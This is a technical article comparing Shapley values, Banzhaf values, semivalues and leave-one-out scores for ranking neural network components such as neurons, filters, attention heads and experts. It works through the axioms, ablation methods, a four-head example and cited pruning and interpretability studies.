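# Banzhaf Values, Semivalues and the Least Core as Alternatives to Shapley Values for Ranking Neural Network Components

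## Scoring network components by removing them in groups

Component ranking orders the parts of a neural network by how much they contribute to what the network does. These parts can be single neurons, the filters of an image classifier, the attention heads of a language model (units that carry information from one position in a text to another), or whole layers. Engineers rank components to prune a network, which means deleting its least useful parts to make it smaller and faster. Interpretability researchers rank them to find the parts responsible for a particular behaviour.

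One family of ranking methods comes from cooperative game theory, which studies how to divide the proceeds of joint work among the participants. These methods switch off many different groups of components, measure the network each time, and turn the measurements into one number per component. The usual choice is the Shapley value, which Lloyd Shapley introduced in 1953. The main alternatives are the Banzhaf value, the wider class of semivalues, and the least core. Researchers also use these methods to score training examples and input features, and much of the evidence comparing the methods comes from that work rather than from studies of network components.

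### The component game

Each component is a player. A coalition is a set S of components that stay on while the rest are off, and the coalition score v(S) is the network's performance in that state. A network with n components has 2ⁿ coalitions, including the empty set and the full network.

Ancona, Öztireli and Gross (2020), in *Shapley Values as a Principled Metric for Structured Network Pruning*, took the neurons or filters of one layer as the players and the network's loss, its average error on a set of examples, as the score. *Shapley Pruning for Neural Network Compression* (2024) also takes its players from within a layer, but uses accuracy on a validation set as the score. Players can be much larger than a neuron. Dixit, Fakhar and colleagues (2025), in *Who Does What in Deep Learning?*, scored the 256 "experts" of Mixtral 8x7B, a language model in which each of 32 layers holds eight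 sub-networks and passes each piece of text to two of them. The number of players depends on the unit chosen. In the five language models of Li and Subramani (2026), in *How Much Do Circuits Tell Us?*, counting attention heads and MLP blocks (the blocks of ordinary neurons between the attention layers) gives between 234 and 1,188 components, while counting individual neurons gives between 229,376 and 350,208.

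The score can be accuracy, loss or a logit, the raw number a model assigns to a possible answer before converting these numbers into probabilities. Loss falls as performance improves, so its sign has to be reversed. More importantly, accuracy changes in steps, while loss and logits change smoothly. In *Vision-Default, Prior-Override*, Lietzow, Bitterman and colleagues (2026) used both kinds of measure on models that handle images and text. They showed a model a blue strawberry, asked what colour a strawberry usually is, and recorded both the gap between the logits for "red" and "blue" and the share of cases in which an intervention changed the answer. An intervention can narrow the gap considerably without changing any answers.

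Whether two components are redundant depends on the score as well as the network, so a ranking is incomplete unless the score is stated with it. Suppose the right answer's logit is 1 below the wrong answer's when two heads are off, and each head raises it by 2. The right answer then leads by 1 with one head on and by 3 with both on. The heads make separate and equal contributions to the logit gap, but they are interchangeable when the score is accuracy, because either one is enough to get the answer right.

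### Ways of switching a component off

Researchers can't simply switch off a single head in a network, so they replace its output with something else. This is called ablation, and it has three common versions. Zero ablation replaces the output with zeros. Mean ablation uses the component's average output over a reference set of inputs. Resample ablation uses the component's output on another input, chosen at random. *Optimal ablation for interpretability* (2024) compares these with several variants, including one that uses a constant optimised to minimise the damage from ablation.

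Park, Jeong and Kang (2025), in *Thinking Sparks!*, give a decomposition that makes the difference plain. Write a head's output on input x as

a(x) = μ + δ(x),

where μ is its average over prompts and δ(x) is the part that depends on the input. Zero ablation removes both terms. Mean ablation keeps μ and removes only δ(x). Resampling, in the same notation, keeps μ and swaps δ(x) for the δ of an unrelated input.

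The usual objection to zero ablation is that it can disrupt components further up the network. In a transformer, the design behind current language models, every component takes its input from a shared running total and adds its output to that total. If one component contributes nothing, later components may receive inputs unlike any they met in training, and the score may drop for that reason even when the ablated component had no part in the task. *Extracting Interpretable Task-Specific Circuits from Large Language Models for Faster Inference* (2024) makes this argument and reports consistent results, with the reduced model having to keep more components to perform well under zero ablation. Mean ablation needs a sensible reference set, which can be difficult to choose. Park and colleagues were working with open-ended mathematics problems, whose prompts vary widely in length and content.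 In a pilot they mean-ablated two different groups of five heads, and both groups took the model's score from about 60 to about 50, so they went back to zero ablation.

In several direct comparisons, the choice of ablation method made little difference. *Compressed Sensing for Capability Localization in Large Language Models* (2026) removed the five heads of Llama-3.1-8B that mattered most for GSM8K, a set of school arithmetic word problems. The average drop was 40.6 when the heads' outputs were replaced with zeros and 36.3 when they were replaced with means, a gap smaller than the standard deviation of either figure. Li and Subramani repeated their zero-ablation experiments with means and reached the same conclusions. In *Investigating Neuron Ablation in Attention Heads* (2024), a vision transformer's loss of performance depended almost entirely on which neurons were removed, rather than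 how. The same paper found one exception in the language model RoBERTa, where results became noisy once more than three quarters of the neurons were removed, and resampling then did best. That is a single model, but it suggests some caution about small coalitions, in which nearly every component is removed. Game-theoretic scores use such coalitions, unlike ordinary tests that remove one head at a time.

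### Marginal contributions and leave-one-out scores

The marginal contribution of component i to a coalition S that does not contain it is the change in score when i joins:

Δᵢ(S) = v(S ∪ {i}) − v(S).

A group's contribution can be negative. When Park and colleagues zeroed one group of attention heads in a 7-billion-parameter reasoning model, the model's score on the AIME 2024 mathematics competition rose from 40.0 to 53.3.

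In a network of n components, each component has 2ⁿ⁻¹ marginal contributions, one for each coalition of the others. The score that takes the least compute is the leave-one-out score, which uses only the contribution to the coalition of all the other components. It is the drop in performance when only that component is turned off. Michel and colleagues applied it to attention heads in 2019. According to *Interpreting Transformers Through Attention Head Intervention* (2026), they tested each of the 144 heads of the language model BERT on several tasks and found that most contributed very little.

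A small invented example, used throughout the rest of the discussion, shows how such a result can mislead. A network has four attention heads. Heads A, B and C are interchangeable, so any one of them adds 1.0 to performance and a second or third adds nothing. Head D does a separate job and adds 0.3 whatever else is on. The sixteen coalitions have only four different scores.

| Heads among A, B, C that are on | Head D | Number of coalitions | Coalition score |
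|---|---|---|---|
| None | Off | 1 | 0 |
| None | On | 1 | 0.3 |
| One, two or three | Off | 7 | 1.0 |
| One, two or three | On | 7 | 1.3 |

The full network scores 1.3. Removing one head at a time gives the following.

| Head removed | Score of the other three | Leave-one-out score |
|---|---|---|
| A | 1.3 | 0 |
| B | 1.3 | 0 |
| C | 1.3 | 0 |
| D | 1.0 | 0.3 |

Only D has a nonzero score, but deleting the other three heads would lower the network's score from 1.3 to 0.3. Each zero correctly measures the effect of removing one head alone. The zeros can't be added to predict the effect of removing all three, because A can be removed without loss only while B or C remains.

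Leave-one-out scores can also give components too much credit. *Rethinking Circuit Completeness in Language Models* (2025) classifies the ways components combine as OR, AND and ADDER gates. Heads A, B and C form an OR gate, and D's contribution is simply added to theirs. In an AND gate both inputs are necessary, so removing one does as much damage as removing both. Two heads that contribute 1.0 together and nothing separately would each get a leave-one-out score of 1.0, for a total of twice their joint contribution.

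Small single-head effects in real networks are therefore hard to interpret. In the *Compressed Sensing* experiments, switching off five random heads of Llama-3.1-8B changed the results on seven of eight benchmarks by less than 3 per cent. Those heads may have been idle, or other heads may have compensated for their removal, and only removing larger groups can distinguish the two cases. Dixit and colleagues found the first case in Mixtral. In one early layer, they could remove seven experts as a group without a significant loss of performance, which is not possible with A, B and C. Removing the one remaining expert cut average accuracy by 16 per cent. Dixit and colleagues also warn that individual scores, including Shapley values and leave-one-out scores, do not show an overlap between two units. Detecting it requires analysing the units in pairs.

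The full set of marginal contributions contains the missing information. Head A could join eight coalitions. It adds 1.0 to two of them (the empty coalition and D alone) and nothing to the six that already include B or C. Head D adds 0.3 to each of the eight it could join. Any sensible average of A's eight contributions is above zero, but its size depends on how much weight each coalition gets, and several such averages exist.

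### Five axioms

Game theorists usually choose between scoring methods by listing properties a good method should have, called axioms, and working out which methods satisfy them. *Nonlinear Axiomatic Attribution for Cooperative Games* (Li, Liu and colleagues, 2026) sets out the five axioms that matter here. These axioms apply to any kind of player, not just neural network components.

- Efficiency: the scores of all components sum to v(all components) minus v(none). In the example, the four scores must sum to 1.3.
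- Linearity: if a new measure of performance is a weighted sum of two old ones, every component's score is the same weighted sum of its two old scores. A head that scores 0.3 on French and 0.1 on German scores 0.4 on the two added together.
- Equal treatment: two components that make the same difference to every coalition containing neither of them get the same score. Heads A, B and C must tie.
- Monotonicity: a component that never lowers the score of a coalition cannot get a negative score, and one that never raises it cannot get a positive score. None of the four heads may fall below zero.
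- Consistency: a component that always adds a fixed amount c scores exactly c, and its presence leaves the others' scores unchanged. Head D scores 0.3, and A, B and C score what they would have scored in a network without D.

Setting c to zero in the consistency axiom gives the rule that a component with no effect on any coalition scores zero. Ancona and colleagues restate that rule for hidden units, along with equal treatment, linearity and efficiency, and illustrate them on a network of four neurons that outputs the larger of two numbers. Removing all four neurons raises the mean squared error from 0 to 50, so efficiency requires their scores to sum to 50. One neuron has an outgoing weight of zero, so it must score 0.

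Leave-one-out scores satisfy four of the five axioms. They are linear, equal for A, B and C, nonnegative in the example, and exactly 0.3 for D. They fail only efficiency, because they sum to 0.3 instead of 1.3. The other four axioms therefore do not prevent a method from giving zero to three heads that together account for most of the network's performance. Preventing that requires either efficiency or a suitable choice of weights.

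### Ranking and allocation

How much that failure matters depends on what the scores are for. An allocation of credit divides the total of 1.3 among the heads, so the size of each score matters, as it does in a claim that some head accounts for a quarter of a model's accuracy. A ranking only puts the heads in order. Doubling every score, or adding 5 to each, makes the allocation wrong but doesn't change the ranking. Basic pruning needs only the ranking, because the engineer keeps the top k components and discards the rest.

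Efficiency requires the scores to add up to the total being divided, so it is hard to drop when the aim is to divide credit. Li and colleagues note that when only the order matters, people often regard it as a redundant normalisation step. *DeRDaVa* (2023), a paper on valuing training data, observes that many studies in that field leave it out.

An allocation has to divide the 1.0 that A, B and C supply jointly, whereas a ranking has to place those three heads above or below D. The right ranking depends on how many heads will be removed. An engineer who has to remove one head should remove A, B or C, because removing any one of them loses nothing. An engineer who can keep only one head should also choose A, B or C, because each is worth 1.0 on its own, compared with 0.3 for D.

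## The case for the Shapley value

The Shapley value averages a component's marginal contributions over every coalition it could join. Economists use it to work out fair payments. Serrano (2007), in *Cooperative Games*, describes the underlying principle as players who contribute more to the groups they belong to receiving more. The main argument for using it on neural networks is a theorem that it is the only score satisfying a short list of axioms.

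### Two forms of the formula

Suppose a researcher starts with all n components off and switches them on one at a time in a random order. Each component gets credit for the change in score when it comes on. Its Shapley value is its average credit over all n! orders:

φᵢ = (1/n!) Σ_π [v(Pᵢ(π) ∪ {i}) − v(Pᵢ(π))],

where π runs over the orders and Pᵢ(π) is the set of components that come on before i. Stier, Gianini and colleagues (2018), in *Analysing Neural Network Topologies*, give this form next to one that sums over coalitions, with neurons as the players. The coalition form is easiest to read when written as

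φᵢ = (1/n) Σ_S Δᵢ(S) / C(n−1, |S|).

Here S runs over the coalitions without i, |S| is the number of components in S, and C(n−1, |S|) is the number of coalitions of that size that i could join. The formula averages i's contributions within each coalition size, then averages the n results.

The two forms agree because, in a random order, the number of components ahead of i is equally likely to be anything from 0 to n − 1, and for each number, every group of that many other components is equally likely to be the one ahead.

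The Shapley value gives each coalition size the same total weight, so individual coalitions get very unequal weights. For a neuron in a layer of 100, the coalition of the other 99 has a weight of 1/100. Any particular coalition of 50 has a weight of less than 10⁻³⁰, because so many coalitions of that size share the same total of 1/100.

For head A in the four-head example, the calculation by size is short.

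| Size of the coalition A joins | Coalitions to which A adds 1.0 | Coalitions to which A adds nothing | Average contribution |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | The empty coalition | None | 1 |
| 1 | D | B; C | 1/3 |
| 2 | None | B and C; B and D; C and D | 0 |
| 3 | None | B, C and D | 0 |

The average of the last column is 1/3. Counting orders gives the same answer, since A adds 1.0 only when it comes on before both B and C, which happens in 8 of the 24 orders. Heads B and C also score 1/3. Head D adds 0.3 in every order, so it scores 0.3. The four scores sum to 1.3. This reverses the leave-one-out ranking, putting A, B and C ahead of D, though only by 0.033.

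### The uniqueness theorem

The Shapley value is the only score that satisfies efficiency, linearity, equal treatment and the rule that a component with no effect on any coalition scores zero. The Encyclopedia of Mathematics entry *Shapley value* gives Shapley's own list, which had three axioms because his efficiency axiom also covered components with no effect.

*Neuron Shapley* (Ghorbani and Zou, 2020) repeats his proof with neurons as the players. For each group of components R, the proof starts with a simple game w_R that equals 1 when every member of R is on and 0 otherwise. Components outside R have no effect, so they score zero. The members of R are interchangeable, so equal treatment gives them equal scores. Efficiency makes those scores sum to 1, so each member gets 1/|R|.

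Every other game is a weighted sum of these simple ones, provided that the score with everything off counts as zero. The weight on w_R is

c_R = Σ_{T⊆R} (−1)^{|R|−|T|} v(T).

Linearity then settles the matter: a component's score must be the sum of c_R/|R| over all the groups R that contain it. The four-head example breaks down as

v = w_A + w_B + w_C − w_AB − w_AC − w_BC + w_ABC + 0.3 w_D.

For instance, when A and B are on, the first two terms add up to 2 and the term for the pair subtracts 1, leaving the correct score of 1. Head A's share is 1 − 1/2 − 1/2 + 1/3 = 1/3, as before.

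All four axioms are necessary. If any one of them goes, other scores become possible.

| Axiom dropped | A score that satisfies the other three | A | B | C | D |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Efficiency | Leave-one-out | 0 | 0 | 0 | 0.3 |
| Equal treatment | Contributions in the single order A, B, C, D | 1 | 0 | 0 | 0.3 |
| Zero for no effect | An equal share for every component | 0.325 | 0.325 | 0.325 | 0.325 |
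| Linearity | An equal share for every component that affects some coalition | 0.325 | 0.325 | 0.325 | 0.325 |

The last two rows match only because all four heads have some effect. If the network had a fifth head with no effect, the rule in the third row would give all five heads 0.26 each, while the rule in the fourth row would give the fifth head 0 and leave the others at 0.325.

The proof above holds for any set of coalition scores, including those from neural networks. Stier and colleagues doubted that the theorem applies to networks because Shapley proved it for superadditive games, in which two separate groups always score at least as much together as the sum of their separate scores. Accuracy doesn't behave like that, and they concluded that symmetry, efficiency and additivity do not easily carry over. This objection would be serious if correct, because redundancy is enough to break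 superadditivity. Heads A and B, for example, score 1.0 each and still only 1.0 together. But the proof never uses superadditivity, and it allows the weights c_R to be negative, as three of them are in the example.

*Axiomatizing the Shapley Value without Linearity* (Young, 1982) replaces linearity with the assumption that a player's score depends only on that player's own marginal contributions. Together with efficiency and equal treatment, this assumption singles out the Shapley value, and linearity then follows. This makes the theorem harder to dismiss for anyone who sees no reason to care about sums of different performance measures.

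The other result addresses the objection that the axioms must hold for every possible game, when a researcher has only one network. Neyman (1989), in *Uniqueness of the Shapley Value*, showed that the axioms still single out the Shapley value even if they hold only for a game's subgames and the sums and differences of those subgames. A network's subgames are its pruned versions, in which some components are permanently off.

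Both results keep efficiency, the only Shapley axiom that the other semivalues do not satisfy. In *Value Theory Without Efficiency*, Dubey, Neyman and Weber call efficiency a natural requirement for fair division, so a defender of Shapley values for networks has to explain why division is the right aim.

### Dividing the loss gap

Ancona and colleagues use Shapley values to explain how much each unit in a layer contributes to the gap between the network's loss with all the layer's units removed and its loss with all of them present. The values add up to exactly this gap, so at least one unit must get a nonzero score whenever the gap is positive. Ancona and colleagues point out that gradient-based scores offer no such guarantee. These scores estimate a unit's importance from the effect of a tiny change in its output, and that effect can be zero even when removing the unit would increase the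 loss substantially.

Their small network for finding the larger of two numbers illustrates the argument. The inputs x₁ and x₂ lie between 0 and 10. One neuron supplies half of x₁ + x₂, a second supplies half of x₁ − x₂ when that is positive, and a third does the same for x₂ − x₁. The fourth is disconnected. The mean squared errors of the sixteen coalitions give the following scores.

| Neuron | Leave-one-out score | Shapley value |
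|---|---|---|
| Half the sum | 29.17 | 37.5 |
| Half of x₁ − x₂, when positive | 2.08 | 6.25 |
| Half of x₂ − x₁, when positive | 2.08 | 6.25 |
| Disconnected | 0 | 0 |
| Total | 33.33 | 50 |

The leave-one-out scores miss the third of the loss gap that appears only when the sum neuron and a difference neuron are off together. Their errors point the same way, so the square of their combined error is larger than the sum of their separate squared errors. The Shapley value splits this third equally between the neurons involved, which makes a statement such as "the sum neuron accounts for three quarters of the loss gap" well defined. However, the order of the neurons is the same in both columns.

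Ancona and colleagues also interpret the size of a single score as the expected rise in loss when a unit is pruned on top of a random subset of the others. This is correct if "random" means first choosing the subset's size, with every size equally likely, and then choosing a subset of that size. Other ways of choosing the subset also give an expected rise in loss, but the resulting scores do not in general sum to the gap.

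Shapley values can be negative, which is useful for pruning because some units reduce accuracy. Ancona and colleagues took untrained networks with random weights and two hidden layers of 2,048 units, and removed every unit with a negative score. Accuracy before pruning was about 10 per cent, which is chance level for tasks with ten classes. After pruning, the best of five networks reached 50 per cent on MNIST (handwritten digits), and the best on CIFAR-10 (small photographs) reached 23 per cent. The result is a good argument for scores that can be negative, but this is true of any average of marginal contributions, not just the Shapley value.

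The main pruning experiments by Ancona and colleagues provide limited support for efficiency, even though Shapley-based rankings did better than the usual heuristics. Many units helped on some images and hurt on others, so their average scores were low even though they were important for part of the data. Ancona and colleagues therefore ranked units by their mean score across images plus twice the standard deviation, which worked significantly better than the mean alone. These adjusted scores no longer sum to the loss gap, so the best-performing ranking did not satisfy efficiency, the property central to the argument.

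### Neuron Shapley

Researchers applied Shapley values to networks well before 2020. Keinan, Sandbank and colleagues (2004), in *Fair Attribution of Functional Contribution in Artificial and Biological Networks*, used them to analyse the effects of lesions, and Stier and colleagues scored a single layer of 40 neurons. Ghorbani and Zou scored all 17,216 filters before the final layer of Inception-v3, a convolutional network that sorts photographs into the thousand classes of ImageNet.

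Ghorbani and Zou used mean ablation, with accuracy as the score. They computed the values on half of the 50,000 validation images and tested them on the other half. Their algorithm removed filters in random orders. Because they cared more about finding the important filters than about exact values for the rest, it concentrated its measurements on filters that might belong in the top 100.

A few filters were critical. Removing the ten with the highest Shapley values cut test accuracy from 74 to 38 per cent. Accuracy fell to 8 per cent with twenty removed and to chance with thirty removed. Removing twenty filters at random made no difference to accuracy.

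Removing about a tenth of the filters at random ruined the network. Once accuracy fell below a threshold, the algorithm counted all further contributions in that removal order as zero, so it measured contributions only to coalitions with roughly nine tenths or more of the filters on. The Shapley formula gives equal weight to every coalition size, but in a network this fragile, almost all the nonzero terms in these values come from the largest coalitions.

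Ghorbani and Zou also changed the score to look for other kinds of filter. In SqueezeNet, a smaller network they had trained to tell men's faces from women's, they scored filters by their contribution to accuracy on a set of photographs balanced by gender and race. Removing the filters with the most negative values raised accuracy on Black women's faces from 54.7 to 81.9 per cent. In Inception-v3, they looked for filters that an attacker exploits by making imperceptible changes to an image to force a wrong answer. Removing sixteen of them cut the attack's success rate from nearly 100 per cent to 0.1 per cent, but also lowered accuracy on clean images from 74 to 67 per cent. They acknowledge that the repair was limited because an attacker who knew which filters were missing could design a new attack.

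The comparisons with other methods also favoured Shapley values. Reducing Inception-v3 to chance accuracy meant removing twice as many filters with neuron conductance, a leading gradient-based method at the time, as with Shapley values. For the class "carousel", removing the top ten filters left accuracy at 20 per cent with Shapley values and 64 per cent with conductance, though each class had only 25 test images, so one image changes accuracy by four percentage points. Shapley values also found class-specific filters better than leave-one-out scores did. These results are good evidence for testing filters in groups, but they don't show that the Shapley weights are the best way to average marginal contributions, because Ghorbani and Zou tried no other average.

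The concentration of importance in a few filters could have been an accident of training. To check, Ghorbani and Zou trained a second SqueezeNet with dropout, which switches off random filters during training to discourage reliance on any one of them. The filters' Shapley values moved closer to zero, and removing the top filters hurt performance less, though removing thirty of them still destroyed it.

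### Outputs with many dimensions

All the scores so far reduce the network's behaviour to one number per coalition, which is awkward when the output is an image or a passage of text. Dixit and colleagues extend the lesion method of Keinan and colleagues to handle such outputs. They record the whole output for every coalition and calculate a separate Shapley value for each dimension of the output. The result for one unit, which they call a Shapley Mode, has the same shape as the output. For a network that generates faces, it is a map of what the unit adds to each pixel.

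The efficiency and linearity axioms have practical uses here. By efficiency, the maps of all the units add up to the difference between the full network's image and the image it produces with every unit off. By linearity, a unit's contribution to the average brightness of a region is the average of its map over that region. A researcher can therefore compute a unit's contribution to this and other weighted sums of the outputs without new ablations. This does not work for accuracy, because accuracy is not a weighted sum of the outputs.

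Dixit and colleagues tried the method on three networks. In a small digit classifier, they found that regularisation, a penalty on large weights during training, concentrated the work in a few hub neurons. In an image generator with 1,987 filters, they found a hierarchy in which broad content comes before fine detail, the reverse of the order in an image classifier. In Mixtral, they identified experts that matter for particular languages.

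Mixtral is far larger than Inception-v3 but has far fewer players, with 256 experts compared with 17,216 filters. Sampling 1,000 orders still took Dixit and colleagues just under nine days on one A100, a data-centre graphics processor. Researchers have now applied the method to large language models, but to score large blocks of the network rather than individual neurons.

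## The case for Banzhaf values and other semivalues

Without efficiency, the other axioms allow a family of scores, called semivalues, rather than a single score. Dubey and colleagues worked out exactly which scores belong to this family. They wanted to measure a player's prospects in a particular role, which does not involve dividing a total.

### One score for each distribution

A semivalue satisfies linearity, equal treatment, monotonicity and consistency. Dubey and colleagues proved that each semivalue corresponds to exactly one probability distribution, ξ, over numbers t between 0 and 1. The score of component i is

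φᵢ = Σ_S q(|S|) Δᵢ(S), where q(s) = ∫₀¹ tˢ(1 − t)ⁿ⁻¹⁻ˢ dξ(t).

The sum runs over the coalitions that i could join, and q(s) is the weight on each coalition of size s.

The formula describes a random experiment in which we draw an inclusion probability t from ξ, switch on each of the other n − 1 components independently with probability t, then switch on i and record the change in score. For a given t, a particular coalition of s components comes up with probability tˢ(1 − t)ⁿ⁻¹⁻ˢ, so the average change over many repetitions is φᵢ.

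Dubey and colleagues also describe semivalues in terms of arrival times. Each component switches on at a random time between 0 and 1, and component i's contribution is the change in score when it switches on. Averaging this contribution equally over all times gives the random-order form of the Shapley value. Other semivalues weight some times more than others.

The distribution ξ enters because the same rule has to work for networks of every size. If n is fixed, any nonnegative weights on coalition sizes will do, provided they add up to 1 over all the coalitions. But consistency also requires that adding an idle component leave the existing scores unchanged. Each old coalition then becomes two, one with the idle component and one without, so the weights for n and n + 1 components must satisfy

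qₙ(s) = qₙ₊₁(s) + qₙ₊₁(s + 1).

Li and Yu's *Robust Data Valuation with Weighted Banzhaf Values* gives an example of a rule that fails this test. In a network of three components, the rule puts all the weight on coalitions of exactly one other component. There are two of these, so each gets 1/2, while the empty coalition and the coalition of two get zero. When an idle fourth component is added, the two zeros force all four new weights to be zero, but two of them have to add up to 1/2, so no rule for four components can extend this one.

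One of the proofs by Dubey and colleagues uses de Finetti's theorem. By this theorem, if reordering an infinite sequence of on-off variables changes no probabilities, the sequence behaves like repeated tosses of a coin whose bias was drawn at random. Here the variables indicate which other components are on, and t is the bias.

Machine-learning papers sometimes use "semivalue" more loosely. *Beta Shapley* (Kwon and Zou, 2021) leaves monotonicity out of its definition, and its general formula allows negative weights. The scores discussed below all meet the stricter definition.

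### Shapley, Banzhaf and Beta Shapley values

The Shapley value comes from a uniform distribution, in which every t is equally likely. The integral is then

q(s) = s!(n − 1 − s)!/n! = 1/[n C(n−1, s)],

which is the weight in the coalition form of the Shapley formula. Dubey and colleagues note that this is the only efficient semivalue.

The Banzhaf value fixes t at 1/2. Each of the other components is on or off with equal probability, so all 2ⁿ⁻¹ coalitions get the same weight:

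φᵢ = (1/2ⁿ⁻¹) Σ_S Δᵢ(S).

The Banzhaf value began as a measure of voting power, the fraction of the other voters' coalitions that one voter can turn from losing to winning. Lionel Penrose devised it in 1946 and John Banzhaf reintroduced it in 1965, according to LibreTexts' *Calculating Power Banzhaf Power Index*. Banzhaf used it to argue that the weighted votes on the Board of Supervisors of Nassau County, New York, were unfair. Under the weights given in Moravian University's *Calculating Power Banzhaf Power Index*, a district with 21 of the 115 votes could never change a result.

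The weighted Banzhaf value fixes t at some other number p, which gives

φᵢ = Σ_S p^|S| (1 − p)^(n−1−|S|) Δᵢ(S).

As p approaches 1, the factor 1 − p shrinks the weight on every coalition except the one containing all the other components, so the score approaches the leave-one-out score. As p approaches 0, the score approaches the component's contribution when all other components are off. Li and Yu point out that every semivalue is an average of weighted Banzhaf values, with ξ giving the weight on each p.

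Kwon and Zou introduced Beta Shapley values for scoring training examples. They draw t from a Beta distribution with density

t^(β−1) (1 − t)^(α−1) / B(α, β),

where α and β are positive numbers and B(α, β) is the constant that makes the total probability 1. The integral has a closed form,

q(s) = B(s + β, n − 1 − s + α) / B(α, β),

so the weights take little work to compute. Beta(1,1) is the Shapley value. Beta(4,1) has density 4(1 − t)³ and favours small coalitions, while Beta(1,4) has density 4t³ and favours large ones. As β grows with α fixed at 1, the score approaches the leave-one-out score.

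Kwon and Zou list the two beta parameters in the reverse of the usual textbook order, so their Beta(4,1) is the textbook Beta(1,4). Li and colleagues print the exponents with the wrong signs, as 1 − β and 1 − α instead of Kwon and Zou's β − 1 and α − 1. The error makes no difference for Beta(1,1), but for Beta(4,1) it gives (1 − t)⁻³, which can't be a probability density because its integral from 0 to 1 is infinite.

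### How the weight spreads over coalition sizes

A component in a network of 100 can join coalitions of 0 to 99 others. The table shows the share of the total weight on small, medium-sized and large coalitions.

| Score | Average size | 0 to 39 on | 40 to 59 on | 60 to 99 on |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Beta(4,1) | 19.8 | 86.5% | 10.7% | 2.8% |
| Shapley | 49.5 | 40% | 20% | 40% |
| Banzhaf | 49.5 | 2.2% | 95.6% | 2.2% |
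| Beta(1,4) | 79.2 | 2.8% | 10.7% | 86.5% |
| Weighted Banzhaf, p = 0.9 | 89.1 | Almost 0 | Almost 0 | Almost 100% |

The Shapley value gives every coalition size the same weight, 1 per cent. The Banzhaf weights peak sharply around size 50, because far more coalitions have about 50 members than have 10 or 90. Sizes 0 to 9 and 90 to 99 together get a fifth of the Shapley weight, but less than 10⁻¹⁷ of the Banzhaf weight. Changing p moves the peak, which narrows as p gets closer to 0 or 1. Beta(4,1) gives the empty coalition 3.9 per cent and larger coalitions steadily less, with about half the total weight on coalitions of 15 or fewer. Beta(1,4) reverses this pattern, giving the largest coalitions the most weight.

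Scores in this family approach leave-one-out scores as p approaches 1, but p has to be very close to 1 before they are similar. With 100 components and p = 0.99, the coalition of the other 99 components gets only 37 per cent of the weight. With p = 0.999, it gets 91 per cent.

A narrow peak can also make the scores add up to much more than the network's performance. Suppose a network of 101 components scores 1 when at least 51 are on and 0 otherwise. Switching a component on changes the score only when exactly 50 others are on. The Shapley values are each 1/101 and sum to 1, while the Banzhaf values are each about 0.08 and sum to about 8. Dubey and colleagues proved a general limit for networks in which no component ever lowers the score. If ξ has a density, the scores sum to at most the density's maximum times the full network's gain over the empty one. This limit equals the gain for the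 Shapley value and four times the gain for Beta(4,1). The Banzhaf value puts all its probability on a single t, so no such limit holds for every number of components.

### The four-head example

Head A adds 1.0 to two of the eight coalitions it could join, so its Banzhaf value is 2/8 = 0.25. B and C also score 0.25, and D scores 0.3. D therefore ranks first by Banzhaf value but last by Shapley value. The four Banzhaf values sum to 1.05, not 1.3.

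A contributes only when B and C are both off, which has probability (1 − t)², so for any other semivalue A's score is the average of (1 − t)² over the distribution of t. The consistency axiom fixes D's score at 0.3 for every semivalue.

| Score | Distribution of t | A, B and C, each | D | Ranked first |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Beta(4,1) | Density 4(1 − t)³ | 0.667 | 0.3 | A, B and C |
| Shapley | Uniform | 0.333 | 0.3 | A, B and C |
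| Banzhaf | Always 1/2 | 0.25 | 0.3 | D |
| Beta(1,4) | Density 4t³ | 0.067 | 0.3 | D |
| Leave-one-out | Always 1 | 0 | 0.3 | D |

A weighted Banzhaf value ranks A, B and C first when p is below about 0.452, where (1 − p)² = 0.3, and ranks D first when p is above it.

The Shapley and Banzhaf values both have an average t of 1/2, so their disagreement can't come from a difference in average coalition size. The average of (1 − t)² is the variance of t plus the square of the average of 1 − t. That square is 1/4 for both values. The variance is zero for Banzhaf and 1/12 for Shapley, so the average of (1 − t)² is 1/4 for Banzhaf and 1/4 + 1/12 = 1/3 for Shapley. The Shapley value ranks A first only because it gives substantial weight to very small coalitions, in which B and C are usually off.

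The Shapley uniqueness proof breaks a game into simple games, and this breakdown shows when the Shapley and Banzhaf values can differ. In the game that needs every member of a group R to be on, each member's Shapley value is 1/|R|. Casajus, Kohl and Näther (2013) show in *Applied Cooperative Game Theory* that each member's Banzhaf value is 1/2^(|R|−1), the chance that all the other members are on. The two values are equal when R has one or two members and differ when it has three or more. For head A, the Banzhaf sum is 1 − 1/2 − 1/2 + 1/4 = 1/4, and only the last term, for A, B and C together, differs from the Shapley sum.

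Banzhaf and Shapley values are therefore identical whenever components interact only in pairs, as in the small network of Ancona and colleagues that finds the larger of two numbers. The network's output is a sum of neuron outputs and its score is a squared error, so expanding the square gives terms that each involve at most two neurons. Both methods give values of 37.5, 6.25, 6.25 and 0, which sum to 50. They also give the same values for the final layer of a network scored by squared error.

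### The merging axiom

Efficiency singles out the Shapley value among semivalues. Lehrer (1988), in *An axiomatization of the Banzhaf value*, introduced a corresponding axiom for the Banzhaf value, which concerns merging two players into one. In a network, merging two heads means treating them as a single component, so that they are always on or off together. The axiom requires the merged component to score at least as much as the two heads' separate scores combined.

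For a linear score, this inequality has to be an equality. If every coalition score changes sign, so does every component's score, and applying the axiom to the reversed game gives the opposite inequality for the original one. Casajus (2010), in *Amalgamating players, symmetry, and the Banzhaf value*, uses this argument to derive the stricter axiom known as 2-efficiency, which requires

score of {i, j} as one component = score of i + score of j.

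The Banzhaf value passes because of its equal weights. For any coalition K without i or j, each of the two components can join K either alone or after the other, which gives four marginal contributions. They add up to twice the gain from adding both components at once, 2[v(K ∪ {i, j}) − v(K)]. The Banzhaf value gives all four the same weight, 1/2ⁿ⁻¹, so the sum for K is the joint gain times 1/2ⁿ⁻², which is the weight a coalition gets in a network with one fewer component. The same calculation doesn't work for the Shapley value, which weights K and K ∪ {j} differently because they differ in size.

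Merging A and B in the example shows the difference.

| Component | Shapley before | Shapley after | Banzhaf before | Banzhaf after |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| A and B together | 0.667 | 0.5 | 0.5 | 0.5 |
| C | 0.333 | 0.5 | 0.25 | 0.5 |
| D | 0.3 | 0.3 | 0.3 | 0.3 |
| Total | 1.3 | 1.3 | 1.05 | 1.3 |

The Shapley value preserves the total, while the Banzhaf value preserves the score of the merged pair.

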